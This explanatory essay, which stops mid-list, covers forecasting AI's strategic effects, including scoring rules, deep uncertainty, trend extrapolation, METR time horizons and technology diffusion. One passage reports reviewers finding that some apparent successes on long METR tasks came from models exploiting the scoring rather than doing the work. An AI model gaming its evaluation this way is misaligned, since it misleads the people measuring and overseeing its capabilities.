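# Why AI's strategic effects are hard to forecast: extrapolation, stated assumptions and useful scenarios

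## Forecasts, scenarios and strategic effects: the basic ideas

Forecasting the strategic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) means predicting how AI will affect war, deterrence and the balance of power among states. Defence ministries do this whenever they order a ship that will serve for decades, and researchers and AI companies do it when they advise governments. They have many measurements of what AI systems can do, but almost no direct evidence of how those systems affect relations between nuclear-armed states, because armed forces have only begun to adopt AI. Forecasters therefore rely on trends, comparisons with a few earlier technologies that seem similar, and argument.

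A *strategic effect* is a change in which states or armed groups can deter, coerce or defeat others. A *capability* is something an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. A program that reads radar images better than a trained analyst has a new capability, but it may have no strategic effect if no armed force ever buys it.

### From a capability to a political outcome

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from doing something by convincing it that the action would probably fail or do it more harm than good. The analyst Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, that deterrence among nuclear powers depends on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. States protect that ability partly by hiding missiles in submarines and on trucks that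 keep moving.

One claim is that AI will let a state find its rival's hidden missiles by combining data from drones, undersea sensors and other sources fast enough to track them. A state that fears losing its missiles might then feel pressure to fire first. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (AI Frontiers, June 2026) raises this worry. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides and judges that the evidence to settle them does not yet exist.

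In the simplest version of the story, five things happen in order:

1. *A measured capability.* In a test, a program picks a submarine's sound or magnetic trace out of recorded data better than human operators do.
2. *A working system.* Engineers join the program to real sensors, batteries and communication links, and the whole thing keeps working in deep water and bad weather.
3. *Adoption and doctrine.* A navy buys the system, trains crews on it and rewrites its war plans to depend on it. This is the military part of *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into routine use by firms, governments and armed forces.
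4. *The opponent's response.* The rival builds quieter boats, sends out decoys, keeps its submarines close to home or puts its land-based missiles on higher alert.
5. *The political outcome.* In a crisis a state gives way to a demand it would once have refused, or fires first for fear of losing its missiles, or behaves exactly as it would have done before.

Only the political outcome is a strategic effect. Test scores measure the capability, and what lies between is engineering, bureaucracy and enemy action.

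Governments sometimes act before the whole chain is complete. Horowitz describes a common life cycle in which people first overrate a new technology, in what he calls a hype period, and later underrate it, in a trust gap. A government that wrongly believes its rival can track its submarines may raise the alert level of its other missiles. A navy in a trust gap may leave a good system unused. The same capability can also have opposite effects. Pattern recognition that helps an attacker find launchers could, Horowitz notes, give a defender earlier warning of a launch and so more time to think before responding.

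### Five kinds of statement about the future

Statements about the chain come in several forms that are easy to confuse. Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, distinguishes prediction from foresight in *Driving in the Dark* (2011), a study of Pentagon planning. Prediction means picking out a particular turn of events, while foresight means identifying the variables that matter and a range of alternatives to prepare for.

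The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, defines a *projection* as a possible future course of some quantity, often computed with a model, that depends on assumptions that may or may not come true. It defines a *scenario* as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions, and adds that a scenario is neither a prediction nor a forecast. A *forecast* is a statement that something will happen by a given time, with a stated or implied probability.

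Here is one statement about AI and submarines rewritten in each form. The dates and numbers are invented.

| Kind | The statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | By the end of 2035 a navy will use AI to follow a rival's missile submarine for thirty days without a break. | 2035 ends and no navy has done it. |
| Forecast | There is a 20% probability that a navy will do this by the end of 2035. | Neither result alone; only a poor record over many such forecasts. |
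| Projection | If detection range keeps growing at its recent rate and submarines get no quieter, AI-aided sensors will cover the exits from the rival's ports by 2035. | A mistake in the calculation. A false assumption makes it irrelevant. |
| Scenario | In 2033 a navy starts to shadow its rival's submarines. The rival finds out, calls its boats home and puts its land-based missiles on alert, and a border clash begins with both sides on edge. | A step that contradicts another, or that could not plausibly happen. |
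| Foresight | Which things decide whether submarines stay hidden (sensors, computing, quieting, decoys), and would the present fleet plan survive each combination? | A factor that mattered and that nobody had listed. |

Foresight is an activity, which is why its row contains a question. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit* guides civil servants through challenging their assumptions, creating scenarios, testing strategies against those scenarios and drawing up plans. Scenarios are one tool for foresight, and forecasts can be another.

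A *conditional forecast* is similar to a projection. An example is that if AI doubles the speed of sensor research, the probability of thirty-day tracking by 2035 is 40%. Someone who makes a projection commits only to the arithmetic, whereas someone who makes a conditional forecast commits to a number that anyone can score if the condition is met.

### Induction and deduction

People reach such statements by two kinds of reasoning. The first, *induction*, infers what will happen from past cases or measurements. Suppose a fleet's missile submarines have completed fifty patrols without a rival detecting them. An analyst may infer that the next patrol will also go undetected. This inference is reasonable but could be wrong, for example if a rival has just installed a new sensor. *Extrapolation* is induction that extends a measured trend beyond the data.

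*Deduction* derives a conclusion that must hold if the stated premises hold. For example, if an attacker cannot destroy a submarine without first locating it, and no attacker can locate this submarine, then no attacker can destroy it. The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But analysts base the second premise, that no attacker can locate the submarine, on those fifty patrols. Arguments about AI and strategy also usually deduce their conclusions from premises drawn from experience.

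### Calibration and the Brier score

If a forecaster gives probabilities, other people can check them against what happens. A forecaster has good *calibration* when the probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibration alone is a weak test. If coups strike 2% of countries in a typical year, a forecaster could give every country a 2% chance every year and be very well calibrated without identifying which governments are in danger. A useful forecaster also *discriminates*, by giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

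The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards both qualities. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, with *o* equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For *n* forecasts:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version doubles these figures for yes-or-no questions, and some writers still use it.)

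Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that a navy will announce an AI sonar programme this year and a 30% chance that its rival will protest in public. The navy announces the programme, and the rival stays silent. Her errors are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the average is 0.065. A colleague who gave 100% to both events gets squares of 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. Although he called one of the two events correctly, his score is twice as bad as the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% both times.

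We can learn very little about either analyst's skill from two forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work Danzig recounts, put more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics to 284 experts over 15 years. Forecasters can also be judged on many forecasts about test scores or weapons orders, because those questions come up often. But whether AI will undermine nuclear deterrence is a single question, and forecasters may wait decades for the answer.

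### Risk, deep uncertainty and Courtney's four levels

A Brier score is most informative when there are many comparable questions and everyone agrees on what would count as an answer. Danzig, drawing on analysts at the research organisation RAND, contrasts a coin toss, where the odds are known, with *deep uncertainty*, where nobody can confidently weigh the variables or perhaps even name them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* explains that experts or interested parties may not know or may not agree on how the driving forces in a system relate to one another, what probabilities to attach to them, and how to value the possible outcomes.

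The hidden-missile claim has all of these problems. Analysts disagree about whether faster detection would calm a crisis or make it worse. They have no shared estimate of the chance of a breakthrough in sensing. A government that expects to own the sensors will also value the result differently from one that expects to be their target. An analyst can still write down "15%", but her colleagues have little reason to adopt her number over their own.

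There are gradations between the coin toss and deep uncertainty. In *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, a 1997 article for business managers, Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie sorted what remains unknown after the best possible analysis into four levels. Danzig supplied a Pentagon example for each level.

- *Level 1, a clear-enough future.* One forecast is precise enough to act on. The Pentagon knows very closely what it will spend on manpower over the next few months, so it can work out the immediate cost of a pay rise.
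- *Level 2, alternate futures.* There is a short list of outcomes and one of them must occur. By the time present military funding expires, Congress will have passed a new bill, extended more limited funding, or done neither.
- *Level 3, a range of futures.* The outcome will fall somewhere within known bounds. Next year's total defence budget is an example: planners can give a band of so many billion dollars, though not the figure.
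- *Level 4, true ambiguity.* Nobody can bound the range of outcomes or be sure of having identified the variables. Danzig's case is the world in which a weapon begun today will have to fight, decades from now.

A single weapons programme, he points out, has parts at all four levels.

The two accounts differ over how common true ambiguity is. Courtney and colleagues thought it rare and usually temporary. Companies considering investing in Russia in 1992 could not outline the property laws they would face, but by 1997 most industries could put bounds on the problem. Danzig thinks long-term security planning always stays at level 4, and that better forecasters would not remove its errors because they come from the nature of the problem. Much of this disagreement comes from different time horizons. A company can often wait until a market takes shape, but a navy has to fix much of a submarine's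 design decades before the boat's last patrol and will have spent the money before the ambiguity clears.

### Incompatible pictures of AI and security

In *AI and International Security*, a paper that the AI company OpenAI released in February 2026, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues tried to identify the technical unknowns about AI that matter most. They reviewed published work and spoke with eighteen officials, former officials and researchers. Their central finding is that AI's future properties are unclear enough to permit "radically different, and often incompatible" pictures of international security. No one they interviewed expressed confidence that they could predict this future.

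The eighteen conversations were all with people who have held posts in the United States, and they do not amount to a survey. Danzig and Horowitz were among the eighteen, so the paper's agreement with them adds little independent support. The finding also rests on published views that Pruet and colleagues cite, which range from AI as a "normal technology" to AI as a source of decisive advantage for whoever has a small lead. They compare AI with lasers and hypersonic missiles, which are also hard to forecast, but uncertainty about those technologies leaves little room for debate over whether small groups could undermine states.

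A short deduction in the paper shows how two pictures of AI's strategic effects can be incompatible. In it, one state leads in AI and another is permanently behind. The weaker state can wait, or it can try to cripple its rival's AI programme. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, attacking leaves the weaker state worse off than waiting. If AI improves abruptly, so that the leader quickly gains a decisive advantage, the weaker state has a much stronger reason to strike early. The two cases differ only in how capability grows with resources. Pruet and colleagues add an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in narrow areas such as cybersecurity.

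They also take the submarine question much further than most. Suppose that by 2030 AI has sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The following decade would then bring a century of advances at the old rate. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class missile submarines makes its first deployment, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. This is a projection in the sense given earlier, because the conclusion follows from an assumed tenfold speedup to which the paper attaches no probability.

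Pruet and colleagues want AI developers to narrow the technical uncertainty about how far AI will speed up military science, whether computing power will decide national power, and how long states will be able to keep secrets. Better answers would help most in forecasting AI capabilities and the systems built on them, and less in forecasting what armed forces then do. Danzig, interviewed for the paper, compared a force that cannot absorb the technology to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut, and warned that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation.

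## How trend extrapolation works and when it fails

Most forecasts of AI capabilities start from a past rate of change and carry it forward, which does not require a theory of why the technology improves. Pruet and colleagues also rely on a past rate when they ask what a tenfold speedup would do to undersea sensing, because the past is the only source for the normal rate of progress they multiply by ten.

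### Trends that lasted

The best-known technological trend is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later the head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. Chipmakers planned around the prediction, which helped keep it true. But steady exponential improvement also occurs in products that have little to do with computing.

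Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene, milk and beer. Solar panels cost $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. The inflation-adjusted price of coal, by contrast, has varied within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-term trend. Someone who assumed in 1980 that each price would keep behaving as it had would have been right about both.

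To test this more widely, Farmer and Lafond put themselves in the position of a forecaster at each possible date in the past. They looked only at the previous six years of costs, extended the trend and compared the result with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. The forecasts were often wrong, but the typical size of the errors grew with the time horizon in a regular way that was similar across technologies. A forecaster can therefore attach honest error bars to a trend, which is hard to do with an expert's opinion. (Expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power, they note, were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.)

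Weapons provide an even longer series. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) studied more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. No single property improved steadily. Their figures imply launch energies of about 110 joules for a longbow arrow of 1180, 3,350 for a Brown Bess musket ball of 1722 and 1,660 for an M27 rifle bullet of 2008. So they multiplied together projectile speed, effective range, projectile mass and rate of fire, each raised to a power. They used a computer to find the powers that made the product grow most smoothly over time. The product follows a curve steeper than an exponential for 800 years. By their formula, it was growing about 1.5-fold a century in 1300 and about 21-fold a century in 2000.

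This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure was built to produce a regular trend. Kott and his co-authors leave open whether it tracks performance at all, and warn that raising its value would not by itself produce a better weapon. In a fairer test, they refitted the powers using only weapons known by 1800, then only those known by 1900, and forecast later weapons with an average percentage error of about 11%. However, they had still chosen the four properties knowing the whole history.

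They forecast a roughly sixfold rise over the best current weapon by 2050, then checked whether known research could deliver it. A 10% faster bullet, an 80% heavier one and computer-aided aiming that extends effective range by 70% would together give almost exactly that increase. The check doesn't prove the forecast, but it would have shown if the forecast depended on something no engineer was working on.

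### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond work with the natural logarithm of cost, because a constant percentage fall then becomes a straight line. Write *y* for that logarithm in year *t*. Their basic model is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the *drift*, the average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The shocks accumulate, so if a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Analysts more often draw a straight line through the data and treat each year's departure from it as temporary.

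To forecast τ years ahead, the analyst takes the latest value and adds τ times the average yearly change over the past *m* years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and τ independent shocks have a combined variance of σ²τ. The analyst has also estimated the drift from only *m* noisy changes. The variance of that estimate is σ²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

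variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose the analyst has 20 past changes to work from, so *m* = 20.

- *Five years ahead.* The bracket is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25. The standard deviation of the error is the square root of that, 2.5σ, and four-fifths of the variance comes from future shocks.
- *Twenty years ahead.* The bracket is 20 + 400/20 = 40, so the standard deviation is about 6.3σ. Half of the variance now comes from not knowing the true drift.

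Looking four times as far ahead therefore makes the typical error about two and a half times as large. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15. With these values and *m* = 20, the central forecast for five years ahead is 61% of today's price, with a band of two standard deviations either side running from 29% to 128%. The central forecast for twenty years ahead is 14%, with a band from 2% to 90%. The twenty-year band is much wider in proportion, but all of it lies below today's price. An analyst using this model would therefore be more confident that panels will be cheaper than today in twenty years than in five, but would know far less about how much cheaper.

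The simple formula is somewhat too optimistic. In the historical tests, the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies because good and bad years tend to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond's model matched the record only after they added this clustering. They also dropped 13 of the 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because those had shown no statistically significant improvement. The published errors therefore describe technologies that turned out to improve, whereas a forecaster in the 1950s could not have known to exclude nuclear power.

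Technologies that improved faster also had noisier records, with σ rising by about three-quarters of any increase in the yearly rate of improvement. Measures of AI capability improve much faster than the price of polystyrene, so if the pattern carries over to AI, forecasts of AI capability need wider bands.

### Several curves fit the same data

An analyst who extends a trend must decide what shape it has. Growth that will never slow and growth that is approaching a ceiling can look identical for years. The usual model of growth with a ceiling is the *logistic* curve, which is S-shaped:

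L(t) = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

*C* is the ceiling, *r* the growth rate and *t₀* the midpoint, when the curve has reached half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the term e^(−r(t − t₀)) is so much larger than 1 that the 1 hardly matters. Dropping it leaves

L(t) ≈ C e^(r(t − t₀)) = (C e^(−r t₀)) e^(rt)

This is an ordinary exponential with growth rate *r*. The ratio of the logistic to the exponential is exactly 1 − L/C, so a technology at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential, and one at 10% is 10% below. Few measurements of AI are precise enough to reveal a gap of that size.

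Analysts can also learn almost nothing about the ceiling from the early data. Those data fix the growth rate *r* and the combined quantity *C* e^(−*r* *t*₀), but doubling the ceiling *C* and moving the midpoint *t*₀ one doubling time later leaves that quantity unchanged. A forecaster who expects growth to stop at ten times today's level and one who expects a thousand times can therefore both cite the same chart.

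Nelson Goodman described a more general version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examined it before a certain date, say 2030, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but if the first claim is true, the emeralds that people first examine in 2030 will be green, and if the second is true, they will be blue.

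*Grue* seems contrived because its definition includes a date, but Goodman answered that this depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with *grue* and its mirror image *bleen* (blue if examined before 2030, otherwise green) would need a date to define *green*. Goodman's solution was that people are right to project the terms they have projected successfully before. Whether or not that settles the philosophical question, it means the preference for *green* comes from outside the observations.

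More than one trend can fit the same data. "It doubles every seven months" and "it doubles every seven months until the end of 2026, and every two years after that" fit measurements taken before 2027 equally well. A sudden change in growth rate is sometimes right, even if it sounds contrived. When Kott and colleagues compared five curves for small arms, one with a sudden change in 1832 fitted slightly better than the smooth curve they preferred. That date is historically plausible, since the percussion cap, the Minié ball and the Dreyse needle gun all arrived between the 1820s and the 1840s. An analyst who knows about those inventions has a reason beyond the data points to take the change seriously.

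Analysts of AI also have to choose which shape of trend to fit. To test whether capabilities had accelerated, the research group Epoch AI compared seven statistical models, including a single straight line, separate lines for *reasoning models* (AI models that work through a problem at length before answering) and other AI models, a line with one automatically chosen break, and several kinds of continuous acceleration. Some of these would give similar values over the period of the data but very different ones a few years later.

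### When a measure stops working

Extrapolation also assumes that a unit of progress means the same thing at the start and end of the series. This holds for electricity, because a kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1960 and 2010. But television sets changed over that period, as Farmer and Lafond point out, so price alone misses most of their improvement.

AI researchers mostly measure capabilities with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with known answers, on which scores can't exceed 100%. Even if AI models improve at a steady pace, their scores will barely move while almost every question is too hard, rise quickly when the models reach the level of the typical question, and flatten as they approach 100%. Researchers call this flattening *saturation*. Extending the steep part of the curve leads to predictions above 100%, while extending the flat part leads to the mistaken conclusion that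 AI has stalled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. It also describes *contamination*, in which test material gets into a model's training data, so that its score partly reflects memory.

One remedy is to combine benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses all the scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Once models have mastered an easy benchmark, the scale continues with harder ones that some of the same models have taken. The index therefore has no built-in ceiling, although it needs a supply of new, harder tests.

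The index reflects only the kinds of task that people turn into benchmarks. In November 2026, Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### When the causes change

Farmer and Lafond's records contain several sharp breaks in trend, which they did not remove. They claim that such breaks are not large or common enough to ruin forecasts across many technologies. This offers little reassurance to someone who relies on a single trend and has reason to think its causes are changing.

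Forecasts can also be based on a proposed cause of progress. *Wright's law* relates a technology's cost to the total quantity produced so far, on the theory that manufacturers learn by doing. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts made this way with forecasts based only on the passage of time. In the great majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Measuring production probably adds so little because production itself usually grows at a fairly steady rate.

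A total's growth rate can also rise when none of its parts is growing faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about eightfold early in 2026. Over that period, OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

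In a made-up example, one firm earns 9 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 10 to 37, 181 and 1,243, growing 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold. A forecast that extends the first year's growth rate is much too low. If the forecast instead assumes that the growth rate will keep rising at the same pace, it will eventually be too high, because combined revenue can never grow faster than tenfold a year if both firms keep growing at their current rates.

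### METR's time horizons

The most widely used trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model would complete half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are. The model usually works several times faster than the human on tasks it completes.

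METR estimates the horizon in several steps:

1. It collects more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead.
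3. It connects the AI model to software tools and runs it six times on each task.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

(This logistic curve runs across tasks of different lengths for one model. It has nothing to do with whether progress over the years will level off.)

A horizon averages over very uneven abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

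METR first reported that horizons were doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) later enlarged its set of tasks, and the doubling time over the whole record barely changed, at about 196 days. The doubling time since 2023 changed more. It was 165 days with the old tasks, while Metavert's reference page, *METR Benchmarking*, gives METR's current figure as about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 104 to 158. The later figure reflects newer models and a statistical correction as well as the longer tasks. Metavert lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a horizon of about 12 hours.

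Small differences in doubling time change a forecast a great deal because doubling time is part of the exponent. Over 24 months, a seven-month doubling time gives 2^(24/7), or about 11-fold growth, and a four-month doubling time gives 2^6, or 64-fold growth. Each forecast in the table starts from a 12-hour horizon.

| Doubling time | Growth over two years | Horizon after two years | In 40-hour working weeks |
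|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | about 130 hours | 3 |
| 158 days | 25-fold | about 300 hours | 7 |
| 129 days | 51-fold | about 600 hours | 15 |
| 4 months | 64-fold | about 770 hours | 19 |
| 104 days | 130-fold | about 1,560 hours | 39 |

Statistical uncertainty in the recent rate alone means the projected task length could be anywhere from seven weeks to about nine months. The forecaster must also choose whether to start the trend in 2019 or 2023, and METR's data can't determine which is right.

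METR's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026, when it added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview to its page, METR also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) had already called the enlarged set nearly saturated in its February progress report. The page lists three later models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, without a time horizon. Cheating also distorts scores most on long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

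Forecasters could accept all of METR's data points and still disagree about what they measure. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a professional's day of work. Its human testers know as little about each task as a new hire would, and real jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at quite different levels. An analyst using the trend to forecast undersea sensing would have to argue that progress on software tasks carries over to sonar.

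METR chose an exponential because it fit the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It didn't use a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because it saw no slowdown that would justify one and because small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. These reasons are sound, but they support the exponential only as a description of the period measured.

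### Breaks in the upward direction

In the recent surprises in AI, progress has been faster than forecast, whereas sceptics of extrapolation usually warn that growth will slow. Farmer and Lafond found that progress ran slightly behind forecasts over the longest horizons, though they had little data for those horizons.

Hong found that the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A high score alone cannot show whether progress has sped up or has jumped once and will continue at its old rate.

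On 5 November, METR published better evidence on that question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records, including test scores for unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that the pace has doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

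Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The bottom of that range is well below the bottom of the confidence interval, so the choice of method is as serious a source of doubt as noise in the data. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

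The internal data help distinguish a single jump from a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. In his view, the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) He also notes that many informed people had expected less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

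Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The scores METR could publish support some acceleration, but less strongly than the evidence its staff saw.

If the acceleration is real, whether forecasters should extend it depends on its cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Researchers had little such help during most of the older trend, so a forecaster who simply extended that trend left out a cause that was only beginning to operate. The effect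 of AI help can also compound, because better models speed up the work that produces better models.

Extrapolating the acceleration itself quickly leads to extreme conclusions. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The mathematics of such curves is one reason to call the extrapolation naive. If the first doubling of the pace takes 12 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the previous one, the doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 24 months. No real process can double infinitely many times, so the trend must break before the 24 months are up, but the curve doesn't show whether it will break after two doublings or ten.

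To find where the trend breaks, a forecaster would have to look at what might hold research back, such as a shortage of chips for experiments or a stage of the work that AI does badly. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so other forecasters have to estimate for themselves when one will slow research.

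## Why a forecast of AI capability is not a forecast of its strategic effect

Suppose an analyst had a table showing exactly what the best AI systems will be able to do in every year until 2040. According to the table, a program in 2031 will detect nine in ten of the submarines that pass within range of its sensors. The analyst still couldn't say whether any state would be able to threaten a rival's missile submarines, because that depends on how many navies use the program, how the submarines' owners respond, and who is in office when a crisis comes. If the analyst published an answer, governments might also act on it in ways that made it wrong.

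### Ding on diffusion and national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that pioneers a technology is often not the one that gains the most power from it. He focuses on *general-purpose technologies* such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry and keep improving for a long time. They take decades to spread, and bring their full benefits only after firms have reorganised their work around them. Ding argues that a country pulls ahead of its rivals by spreading such a technology more thoroughly through its whole economy, and that it does this in large part through a broad supply of ordinary, competent engineers. Older accounts of the rise and fall of great powers focused instead on which country dominated the newest and fastest-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the late 18th century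 or chemicals in the late 19th.

Before the First World War, for example, Germany dominated the production of synthetic dyes and led in much of chemical science, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, which depended on large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because computers spread more slowly through the rest of the Japanese economy. Someone in 1980 with a perfect forecast of which country would make the best memory chips could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which country would be more powerful.

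There have been only a few industrial revolutions, and each has several explanations. Japan's growth also stalled after its property and share prices crashed, and the United States had a much larger population and home market throughout. Still, these cases show that leading in the newest industry does not guarantee leading in power.

Ding's book is about economic power. *Engines of Power* (2021), which he wrote with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, extends the theory to armed forces, with electricity as its main case. Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology's military effects to be broad, to arrive late, and to come partly through the productivity of civilian industry. An analyst in 1890 looking for a decisive electric weapon would have missed most of electricity's later military effects, which came through radios, radar and the factories that built other equipment.

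Some technologies have strategic effects without spreading widely. Only a handful of states have ever had nuclear weapons, and no economy depends on them, yet they transformed deterrence within a few years. Ding's history is a useful guide if AI strengthens a country mainly by making its whole industrial base more productive. But the number of trained engineers in ordinary firms matters much less if a single codebreaking unit or submarine-tracking centre can supply the advantage.

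### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as another powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity, and expect its effects to unfold over decades. In a World Bank lecture of the same title, Narayanan describes four stages between the laboratory and those effects: methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and adaptation by people and institutions. Testing a model gives information about the first stage, but Narayanan points out that it doesn't show whether the products built on the model are useful.

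In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean weak or predictable. They write that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress because they emerge from how people use a technology. They cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, about what the world would look like by 2026. They consider his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". His predictions about its social effects, they say, mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has since agreed. This is only one forecaster, but his essay shows that someone can forecast capability unusually well and still get most of its social effects wrong.

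Deployment, which makes a capability available, is different from diffusion, which requires people to use it. A company can now deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Rules and institutions slow diffusion further. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the people involved know the harm this delay causes.

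The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its biggest disagreement with them is over recursive self-improvement, which it expects to begin within two to ten years. It also makes two objections to their view of how fast advanced AI will spread.

- *The boldest users set the pace.* Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to cautious institutions, such as hospitals that have barely adopted AI tools for predicting sepsis. The AI Futures Project answers that doctors simply started asking ChatGPT for advice, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. For its own forecast it needs rapid adoption by only three groups, namely AI companies, governments and armed forces.
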